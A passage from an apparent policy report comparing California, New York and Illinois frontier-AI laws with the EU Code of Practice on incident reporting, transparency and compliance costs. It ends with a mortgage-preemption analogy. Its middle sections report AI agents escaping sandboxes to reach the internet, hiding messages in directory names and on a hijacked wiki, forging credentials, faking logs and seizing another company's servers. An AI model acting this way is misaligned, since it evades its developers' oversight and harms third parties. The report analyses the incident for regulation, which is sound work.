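Better evidence would not make the agreements equivalent to the rest of the state laws. Even if the testing record were perfect, it would take a statute to give an engineer the right to sue an employer who punished her for raising a concern, or to let the public read the company's safety plan.

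## How the European code compares with state safety duties

Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, a developer could also have satisfied California's requirements by signing the EU Code of Practice. The code matches SB 53 far more closely than a CAISI agreement does. It covers most of the same subjects, often in more detail, and the European Commission can impose much larger fines than California can. But most of what a company writes under the code goes to officials in Brussels, and California has no right to see it.

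### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the risks of large-scale harm that come with advanced capabilities. They must also secure their models and report serious incidents. The Act gives few details on how to do this, and the code supplies them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

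A company that does not sign the European code must still obey the EU AI Act and show in some other way that it does. Even for companies that sign, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the outset that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

According to the European Commission's public list of signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which deals with severe risks. All five developers that had CAISI agreements by mid-2026 had therefore signed at least that chapter, and either commitment would have qualified them under Lehane's rule.

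The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. Officials can now demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). They can also order a recall. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

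Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. California would have to prove 600 violations of SB 53 to reach the same figure.

### What a signatory must do

A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework, much as a large developer does under SB 53, but the code is more specific about what goes into it. For each of the main risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must describe the precautions each tier would call for and estimate when it will build a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of approving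 the framework.

The company then has to decide whether each model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its own tests. If they are not, it must reduce them before going ahead with developing, selling or using the model. SB 53 has no such rule, although a company could bind itself to one by including it in its framework. The company chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, which makes the European rule less strict, but it has to justify them to a regulator. California's attorney general can enforce a company's framework but cannot require the company to improve a weak one.

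Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The code sets no minimum number of casualties for any of these risks. A model that could swing an election through mass deception would pose a systemic risk in Europe, but it would fall outside SB 53 unless it also threatened enough casualties or property damage to count as a "catastrophic risk". CSIS found that no current state law covers as broad a range of models, risks or kinds of harm as the EU regime does.

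Before selling a model, the company writes a "Model Report" for the AI Office. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge for themselves. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company ordinarily has to update the report at least every six months.

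Under the code, independent outside evaluators must also test a new model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. Unlike the Illinois auditors, these evaluators test only the model. The company reviews whether it is following its own framework.

The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on what happened. They run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect that it was:

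- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The company must update the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

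| Duty | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Required, with measurable risk tiers and a safety margin | Required, but the company chooses its own thresholds and method |
| Hold back a model with unacceptable risks | Required, by the company's own criteria | Only if the company's framework promises it |
| Report on each new model | Full report to the AI Office | Public report with summaries of the risk assessments |
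| Report risks from internal use | Covered by the framework and Model Report | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Use outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used them |
| Report incidents | Two to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger |
| Publish safety documents | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Framework and transparency report, with redactions |
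| Protect whistleblowers | Non-retaliation is one sign of a "healthy risk culture"; separate EU law gives protection | Employees can sue |
| Who can seek a penalty | European Commission | California's attorney general |

The European code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as an example of good practice, but leaves their legal protection to an EU directive and the national laws that implement it. An engineer in San Francisco who was fired for reporting a danger could hardly rely on those laws in a California court.

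### Is the code weaker on transparency?

*The Safe Harbor Trap* called the code "significantly weaker on actual transparency" than SB 53. It said the code mostly involves giving information to regulators and customers when they ask, and that public disclosure is optional.

The European code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to send the AI Office their frameworks and Model Reports whether or not anyone asks. A separate transparency chapter covers technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build products on a model. California's officials receive much less. They can read the public documents, and they get a confidential summary of risks from internal use, but SB 53 gives them no routine access to full test results.

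The critics are right that the European code guarantees the public less information than SB 53 does. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company first decides whether publication is necessary, and the AI Office would have to challenge that decision afterwards. A signatory also does not have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework, and to publish a report with every new frontier model, even an unremarkable one. The developer can redact sensitive details but must explain the redactions.

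The code does more for public knowledge than SB 53 in one respect, which the critics leave out. After releasing a model, a signatory must ordinarily give independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. SB 53 gives outside researchers no right of access.

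The European code requires companies to tell the public less than California's SB 53 does, but to tell a regulator much more. If California had accepted the code instead, its residents would have lost a guaranteed right to read each company's safety framework, and its officials would have gained nothing, because companies send the fuller documents to the EU regulator in Brussels.

### The escape of July 2026

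OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the escape back to May. OpenAI was training several research models that it never intended to release, and it had cut many of the training environments off from the internet. On May 12, an AI agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that stores software packages. Two weeks later, an agent used the same service to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not realise how significant it was.

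OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests. By July 8, the agents had set up a new message board there and were online again, looking for answers to test questions, most of which no OpenAI model had solved. By July 12, they had administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers and had collected passwords and keys from four regions. They also obtained some private data. Between July 13 and 19, agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

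Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls IM1. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and disclosed this the next day. OpenAI (2026) added a week later that the models had used exposed passwords to get into accounts on four other services.

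### Did SB 53 require a report?

Nobody died or suffered an injury, which rules out most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Did the July escape qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or taking them, that results in death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI does not mention any theft of weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | No. The damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
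| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt |
| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably yes |

By OpenAI's own account, the first secret messages and the first unauthorised internet access came during training runs, not evaluations. This makes it harder for the company to rely on the exception for tests designed to provoke deception.

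OpenAI would have a better argument that its agents broke rules without deceiving anyone, since finding a way onto the internet is not a lie. But the agents also hid messages in directory names, forged administrator credentials, and faked the activity logs that METR examined.

California would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's own statements would help the state, because the company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching "a level of capability that could allow for real loss of control". The state would also have to show that the model concerned had passed the 10^26 threshold, but OpenAI says only that IM1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

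If the fourth kind did apply, OpenAI owed California a report by August 4, 15 days after it made the connection to Hugging Face. It might have owed one in June, if what its team saw in late May already met the definition. More than two weeks before OpenAI published its full account, state officials had decided that no report was due. On the facts now public, their decision looks doubtful, though not clearly wrong.

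### Did the code require one?

The code's rule for an attack like this is much simpler. A signatory whose model causes a serious cybersecurity breach must report it within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Administrator-level control of another company's servers is a serious breach on any ordinary reading. Counting from July 20, OpenAI's report was due by July 25.

A lawyer for OpenAI could raise two objections. The first concerns the code's definition of "serious incident," which comes from the AI Act. In draft guidance on other kinds of AI systems, the European Commission (2025) quotes the definition as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. These include death and serious damage to property, but not hacking, so the lawyer might argue that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the listed harms. The AI Office would probably reject this argument,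 because it would leave the five-day deadline with little effect and the code's own terms call for interpreting it in light of its purpose.

The other objection is more serious. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Act's duties for these models apply once a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released IM1. But the code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model".

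If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, that model's part in the attack would probably have been enough to require a report, whatever IM1's status. The US administration had approved GPT-5.6 Sol's full release on July 8, two days before the agents found the Hugging Face passwords. OpenAI had weakened the model's safeguards for the test, but the code generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.

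Foo (2026) reported on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the European Commission on hacking by their models. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has disclosed whether OpenAI submitted a formal report within five days.

### Would deference have helped?

In this case, the European rule was better than California's. The same would be true of some other incidents, but not all of them.

| Incident | SB 53 | EU code |
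|---|---|---|
| A model hacks another company and nobody is hurt | No report unless the model also deceived its developer in a dangerous way | Five days |
| Thieves steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Five days |
| A user dies after following a model's advice | Probably no report | Ten days |
| A model deceives its developer, but nothing else goes wrong | 15 days, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No fixed deadline |

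The last row describes a gap in the code. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, making about 18,000 posts over two months. According to The Next Web, outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI did. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, but because nobody has shown measurable harm, it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. The code calls an event like this a "near miss" and may require the company to update its Model Report within a reasonable time, but that is a weak way to warn a regulator about a model that is evading its developer.

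Deferring to the European code would not have produced another report about the Hugging Face attack, even if California had deferred only on hacking and kept its own rule on deception. OpenAI had signed the code, and the AI Act applied to it whatever California did. Deference would only have removed California's rules, and full deference would have removed the one on deception, which arguably applied.

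California could instead copy the code's five-day rule for serious cyber breaches into its own law. Under that rule, a state official would have learned of the break-in by July 25, and the attorney general could have sued if the report was late. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

### The investigations in Brussels

Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break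 out of.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had attacked three organisations during testing. The investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

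The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. SB 53 leaves less room for this dispute because it requires a company's framework to cover risks from using its models internally, and the state's incident form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. If California had deferred to the code and the lawyers turned out to be right, the tests that led to the year's best-known AI safety incident might have fallen outside both governments' frontier rules.

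Even a clear finding against OpenAI by the European Commission would not give California a remedy. The Commission enforces EU law, and any fine would go to the EU. If it ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model or change its safeguards, the order might apply only in Europe. OpenAI might well make the same changes everywhere to avoid maintaining two sets of safeguards, but California could not require it to.

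A breach of the AI Act would not prove a breach of SB 53. The Commission could fine OpenAI for assessing its risks badly, while SB 53 mainly penalises a company for failing to publish or report, breaking its own framework or misleading people. The most useful finding for California would be that OpenAI did not follow a framework it relies on in both places. The attorney general would still have to bring a case in a California court, and the underlying documents could be hard to get because the AI Office has to keep what companies send it confidential. California would also have no say in whether the Commission settled or dropped the matter.

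### What would settle the comparison

The most useful missing facts are when OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office and what it disclosed. A detailed report by July 25 would show that the five-day rule works under pressure. If OpenAI gave only a short briefing at the end of the month, then the rule, though good on paper, got officials little more than OpenAI had already told the public.

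The Commission also needs to decide, probably with a court's help, whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. If it does not, the code loses much of its advantage on incident reporting, since developers often test their most capable models for months before releasing them. California could clarify its own law more quickly by explaining how it interprets the deception category in light of OpenAI's August account.

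Public disclosure is easier to check. The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower than California's, so some models fall under the European rules but not SB 53. Signatories' publications about those models show how much disclosure the code produces without a state law also requiring it. If signatories routinely publish full summaries, the critics' complaint about transparency matters little in practice. If they publish little or nothing, the safety documents that Europeans can read about the largest models may exist more because of California's law than because of the European rules.

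## How much differing state laws cost developers

Neither a federal testing agreement nor the European code covers everything in the state laws. A state might still have reason to accept one of them if complying with several state laws at once cost developers a great deal. Supporters of a single standard often cite the number of AI bills in state legislatures as evidence that it does.

### From 1,500 bills to three laws

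In August 2025, OpenAI warned of a patchwork of "some subset of the 1,000" bills then pending in state legislatures. In 2026, lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by Engine, an advocacy group for startups.

Neither OpenAI nor Engine named the legislative tracker behind its figure, so it is hard to check what either total includes. Some AI-related bills would not burden developers. Engine's survey covers a Tennessee law that commissions a study of chatbots and an Arizona measure that directs state agencies to find uses for AI. One law can also have several bill numbers. New York's RAISE Act went through the legislature in 2025 as S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B. The 2026 amendments were S. 8828 and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE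 Act)* (2026), A. 9449. A tracker that counts by bill number would count this law four times over two years.

Most bills also fail. Politico, reporting on OpenAI's campaign in the states, put the number signed into law in the dozens.

| What is counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced in 2026 | More than 1,500, in 45 states | Engine |
| AI bills signed into law | Dozens | Politico |
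| Chatbot bills introduced in 2026 | Close to 100, in 34 states | Engine |
| Chatbot bills signed into law in 2026 | At least a dozen | Engine |
| State laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models | Three | The statutes |
| Those in force in early December 2026 | One | The statutes |

Only two of the bills signed in 2026, New York's amendments and Illinois's SB 315, belong in the last group of laws. They make up about one in 750 of the bills introduced. Engine says part of a Connecticut law, SB 5, also regulates frontier developers, but it still counts Illinois as the third state to legislate on catastrophic risk. CSIS also tracked frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Including all of these would bring the total to six.

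Developers don't have to comply with a bill unless it becomes law. The large number of proposed bills still matters, because a company's policy staff have to follow bills that may never pass, and a legislature that considers enough bills may eventually pass a bad one.

### The three laws side by side

This table is based on the enacted texts from the California Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly, and the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

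| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
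| Who receives ordinary incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Fees | None | A share of the office's costs | A share of the agency's costs |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

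Published summaries of New York's law disagree, particularly on audits. The amended act does not require one. According to CSIS, the first version of the bill did, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. Developers must still describe how they use third parties to assess their risks, and state in each transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. A separate New York bill may have added to the confusion. Engine reports that the state Senate passed S 1169, which would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems to prevent discrimination.

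Summaries of the state laws contain other errors. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a bulletin from the law firm Skadden, give New York a test of $100 million in computing costs and a catastrophic-risk threshold of 100 people. The cost test comes from the 2025 version of the act, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), and the amended act sets the risk threshold at more than 50 people. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, but the statute allows 72 hours. These mistakes slightly support the patchwork argument, because they show that keeping up with three laws takes some care, even for a large law firm and a think tank.

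### Duties that one document can satisfy

All three acts list the same ten topics for a frontier AI framework, in nearly the same words. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer can write to New York's standard and publish one document for all three states.

For transparency reports, each state also requires the same seven basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, and the same four summaries from large developers. Each accepts a system card that contains this information. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which might mean publishing one extra file.

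Developers were already doing much of this writing before any state required it. According to the California Assembly's September 2025 floor analysis, Anthropic told lawmakers that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic supported the bill and stood to gain from binding its rivals to the same standard. But it had already published a safety policy and detailed system cards, so the claim is plausible at least for Anthropic.

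Penalties can add up even when the laws share wording. From 2028, a large developer that breaks one promise in its framework could violate all three laws at once, with maximum penalties totaling $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat. Having several enforcers therefore raises costs, but only for companies that break their promises.

### Duties that add work

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident in 2027 would have to notify four offices in three states, because Illinois requires a report to both its emergency agency and its attorney general. The states ask for much the same information, mainly the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. The company can write one report and send it to all four offices within 72 hours, which also meets California's 15-day deadline.

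A 72-hour deadline gives developers little time to investigate. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a company might not know all the facts even after 15 days. All three laws ease this problem by allowing an amended report later. But the time pressure comes from the strict deadline, not from differences between state laws. If Congress replaced the state rules with a national 72-hour deadline, as the FRONTIER Act would, developers would avoid the extra filings but have just as little time to investigate.

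The same reasoning applies to Illinois's audit requirement, which is probably the most expensive duty in any of the three laws. Only Illinois requires an audit, so no developer has to do it twice, and the main federal bills would also require outside audits. A fair estimate of what differing state laws cost should count only the extra money a company spends because the rules come from several governments, not the cost of meeting the strictest version of each duty.

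One of the few remaining items is the summary of risks from internal use, which is due every three months by default. California lets a company choose another schedule, but New York and Illinois must approve any change to theirs. In the worst case, a company would send 12 summaries a year on three different schedules, instead of the four it would send to a single regulator. If all three states accept the same schedule, it can send them the same document.

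Registration is more of a nuisance. New York and Illinois both require a disclosure statement with the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. It has to refile after any material change, so a developer that raises money often might have to update two forms several times a year. Neither state has to approve the statement, but a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

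### Whether any two laws conflict

Obeying one of the three frontier acts does not seem to require a company to break another. None of them forbids a report, publication or audit that another requires, and where their deadlines differ, a company can comply by meeting the shortest. All three also let developers redact published documents to comply with any other state or federal law, so a secrecy rule in one state would not normally force a company to break a publication rule in another.

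Auditing is the most likely source of trouble. Starting in 2029, California's AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from conducting "covered" AI audits, which Xinhua describes as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The auditor required by Illinois law must also assess a developer's internal controls. AB 1405 probably doesn't cover that audit, because "state law" more likely means California law. If it did cover an Illinois audit carried out in San Francisco, the developer would need an auditor who was registered in California and also met Illinois's tests of competence and independence. That might leave very few auditors to choose from, but the developer could still obey both laws.

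Regulators can interpret the same wording differently. California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. From January 2027, a New York official could apply almost the same definition and decide that a similar incident must be reported. A cautious company would report to both states, but it would still have to pay lawyers to work out how each regulator interprets the definition.

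State chatbot laws come closer to conflicting. According to Engine, Washington requires companion chatbots to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm, while Tennessee has made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. A company could probably satisfy both by directing users to a crisis line. But it would want legal advice before training its model to reply more sympathetically, and it can't easily train a separate model for Tennessee.

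### What anyone has measured

California's lawmakers saw estimates of what SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. In August 2025 the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and then $2 million a year for its eight planned staff and consultants. After incident reports moved to the Office of Emergency Services, the committee estimated that office's costs at perhaps the low millions of dollars a year. These figures depend mostly on how many staff each agency would need.

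The industry's complaints also included few numbers. The floor analysis quotes the trade groups calling quarterly summaries unnecessary and a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation. These objections are to SB 53 itself and would apply equally to a federal law with the same terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* does address inconsistency, warning that AI companies could face 50 different safety standards and reporting agencies, which would drive up compliance costs. By December 2026 they faced three, and the standards were very similar.

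No academic study or industry survey seems to have measured what the frontier laws cost developers. Estimates for state privacy laws or rules on hiring software would be poor substitutes, because those laws can apply to many ordinary businesses, which may have to respond to individual customers or check individual decisions. The frontier laws require a few very large companies to produce a few documents.

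As a rough illustration, suppose a developer needs two extra full-time staff for each of New York and Illinois, at $500,000 a year per person, twice what California's Department of Justice budgeted per post. Suppose also that each state's office costs $3 million a year to run, split equally among six developers. Each developer would then spend $1.5 million a year per state, or $3 million in total. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.015% for one with $20 billion.

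The inputs are guesses, and money may not be the best measure if the extra staff are safety researchers whom the company cannot easily replace. But the calculation also shows why developers worry about more states passing laws. If all 49 other states passed laws that each needed separate staff and a separate fee, the extra cost would be $73.5 million a year, or almost 15% of the smaller company's revenue. The total cost therefore depends heavily on whether new states copy the existing laws closely enough for the same staff to handle them.

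### Startups that build on large models

Engine thinks the similarity of the three frontier laws "should worry everyone else", meaning everyone except the largest developers. It thinks a standard designed around the biggest models still affects the startups that build products on them.

The standard reply is that the laws don't apply to those startups. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer under New York's act if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model. This includes companies that access the model through an API, which lets one company's software use another's.

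That does not quite address Engine's claim, since a law can affect companies it does not regulate. A developer might raise its prices to cover its compliance costs. On the figures above, if a developer with $20 billion in revenue passed on the whole $3 million evenly, a startup spending $100,000 a year on its models would pay an extra $15 a year. The smaller developer would charge an extra $600. Paperwork could be a bigger burden. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, which summarizes the law as it stood before the 2026 amendments, predicted that unregulated businesses might feel its effects through "vendor diligence", the checks that companies make on their suppliers. For instance, a hospital might ask a ten-person startup to explain the safety framework of the model behind its product. The startup could at least send a link to the framework the developer has published.

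Startups that modify a model have a better reason to worry about Illinois. The California and New York laws count the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use in training. The Illinois law omits that wording and covers anyone who trains a frontier model with enough computing power to meet the definition, which counts both the original training and later fine-tuning. A startup that downloaded a very large open model and fine-tuned it slightly might therefore have to count the original developer's computing power towards its own total. Legislators almost certainly did not intend that, and could have ruled it out with a sentence in the statute. A startup caught this way would face no civil penalty under the act unless it had over $500 million in revenue, but it might have to produce a transparency report and incident reports.

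Engine makes a much stronger case about other kinds of AI law. Oregon lets individuals sue over violations of its chatbot law. Tennessee's law carries $150,000 in damages and criminal liability, and lets courts order a company to shut down or retrain the model. Georgia's law covers chatbots embedded in other products. A startup that sells a tutoring chatbot in all three states has to deal with three different laws, probably without a legal department.

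A single standard for frontier safety would barely help that startup, because the July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave most laws like these in force. The tutoring company also would have gained nothing if California had accepted OpenAI's federal testing agreement in place of SB 53.

### Convergence so far, and what could end it

In July 2026, lawyers described the same Illinois act in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine called the frontier laws of Illinois, California and New York "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national compliance standard. Levi and colleagues wrote that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". Both can be right, because the second description seems to cover AI laws more generally. Levi and colleagues also advise developers to work out how to integrate their Illinois compliance programmes with any they have for California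 and New York, which would make little sense if the three laws conflicted.

Nearly all of the nine frameworks CSIS compared require developers to publish a safety framework, assess risks and make some effort to reduce them. They differ in which companies, models and harms they cover. Most of those differences come from the European code, the vetoed SB 1047 and bills that have not passed. The three enacted laws barely differ on any of these points.

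A fourth state, Michigan, could change this. According to CSIS, a bill there, H.B. 4668, would cover developers that spend over $5 million on computing for a given model and spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous 12 months. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS thinks legislators may soften the bill before it passes, as they did in California and New York.

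The existing laws could also diverge if New York uses its power to add reporting rules or California changes its definitions after a yearly review. Officials in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to their own acts in yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029. No state has to consult the others. If California lowered its computing threshold and the other two did not, some developers would need a framework in California but have no duties under the other two laws. Adopting the recommendations that Newsom released in November, which include emergency shutdown orders, would make California's law differ much more from the others.

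### How to find out what the laws cost

Developers will soon be able to measure the cost of extra state laws, because they had to comply only with California's in 2026 and will have to comply with all three in 2027. A developer that tracked its staff hours, legal bills and fees could compare the two years and reasonably estimate what the second and third laws cost, before the Illinois audit makes the comparison harder. It would have to separate out the cost of safety documents it would have written anyway, and the cost of meeting New York's and Illinois's shorter deadline, which a single national law might also impose.

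Developers that want preemption have a reason to report high costs, so an outside accountant should check their figures. New York and Illinois must each publish a new register of the large developers that have filed statements, which will help a little by showing how many companies are sharing the fees. Outside estimates of that number have varied. CSIS, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counted three known models above the computing threshold in May 2026. They all came from OpenAI and xAI, fewer developers than Brookings had estimated.

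The most useful evidence of the cost to startups would be changes in the prices and contract terms developers offer after January, and any decision to keep a model out of New York or Illinois. A developer that gave up customers in New York to avoid the RAISE Act would show that complying would have cost it more than those customers were worth.

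## What happened when other fields moved to a single standard

Other industries have already been through versions of the move from several rules to one, which nobody can yet observe in AI safety. In 2004, a federal agency exempted national banks from state mortgage laws. Congress allowed only two sets of car emissions standards and overrode many state rules on medical devices. US derivatives regulators accept some foreign rules in place of their own.

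### Mortgage lending

From 1999, about 20 states passed strong laws against predatory lending. These laws restricted loan terms that often led to default, such as penalties for early repayment, and some made lenders check that borrowers could afford to repay. The main federal law was much narrower, covering only the most expensive loans, about 1% of subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), according to Di Maggio and Kermani's *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2016).

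In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey those laws, so researchers could compare the two groups.

In *The Preemption Effect* (2010), Ding, Quercia and colleagues examined about 1.07 million mortgages issued between 2002 and 2006. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and they adjusted for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other differences.

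Among fixed-rate refinancing loans that national banks issued before the exemption, the odds of default were 35% lower in states with strong laws than in other states. Among those issued in 2005 and 2006, the odds were only 21% lower. The relative odds therefore rose by about 20%, while those for independent companies' loans barely changed. Ding and colleagues attributed the difference to the exemption. The same calculation gave very different results for other kinds of loan.

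| Type of loan | Estimated effect on odds of default, loans from 2004 | Loans from 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinancing | +20% | +20% |
| Adjustable-rate refinancing | +1% | About zero |
| Fixed-rate home purchase | +2% | −10% |
| Adjustable-rate home purchase | −23% | −31% |

Only the first group, about a sixth of the loans, shows a clear increase. Ding and colleagues suggest that purchase loans differ because most state laws were stricter about refinancing, so the exemption changed less for them. That is plausible, but it does not explain why national banks' purchase loans did so much better than the independents'. If something other than state law could change the odds by 31% in one market, it could also explain part of the 20% increase in another.

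The journal version by Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012), *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*, also found that the exemption raised the risk of default. But according to its abstract, the evidence is most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 report found almost no effect. Both versions found that refinancing loans became riskier, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

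The 2010 report has more direct evidence on loan terms. In states with strong laws, the share of national banks' fixed-rate refinancing loans with at least one risky feature rose from 11% before the exemption to 29% in 2005–2006. It rose in other states too, from 28% to 45%, but by a smaller proportion. (A Columbia Law School program on state attorneys general funded the research, according to Americans for Financial Reform, and attorneys general had an obvious interest in the answer.)

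John Dugan, the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, rejected the idea that preemption had caused the mortgage crisis. In *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010), he told a federal inquiry that national banks made only 10.6% of subprime loans from 2005 to 2007. Lenders subject to state law made 72% of all non-prime loans, a broader category. About 22% of national banks' non-prime loans went into foreclosure, compared with 25.7% for the whole market.

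Those figures are good evidence that preemption did not cause the whole crisis. The exemption may still have done harm, because a bank can lend more safely than its competitors while taking more risks than it used to.

Poor supervision does not seem to explain the problem either. Di Maggio and Kermani cite research showing that federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. But on mortgage terms, the federal examiners had weaker rules to enforce.

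The harm also took years to appear. Di Maggio and Kermani compared counties where national banks did a lot of the lending with counties where they did little. They estimate that the exemption increased annual lending by about 11% in 2004–2006. In the counties with the most national-bank lending, it reduced delinquencies by about 30% during the boom and raised them by a similar amount in the recession. Easier credit apparently helped struggling borrowers keep up their payments for a while. An official who reviewed the exemption at the end of 2005 might well have called it a success.

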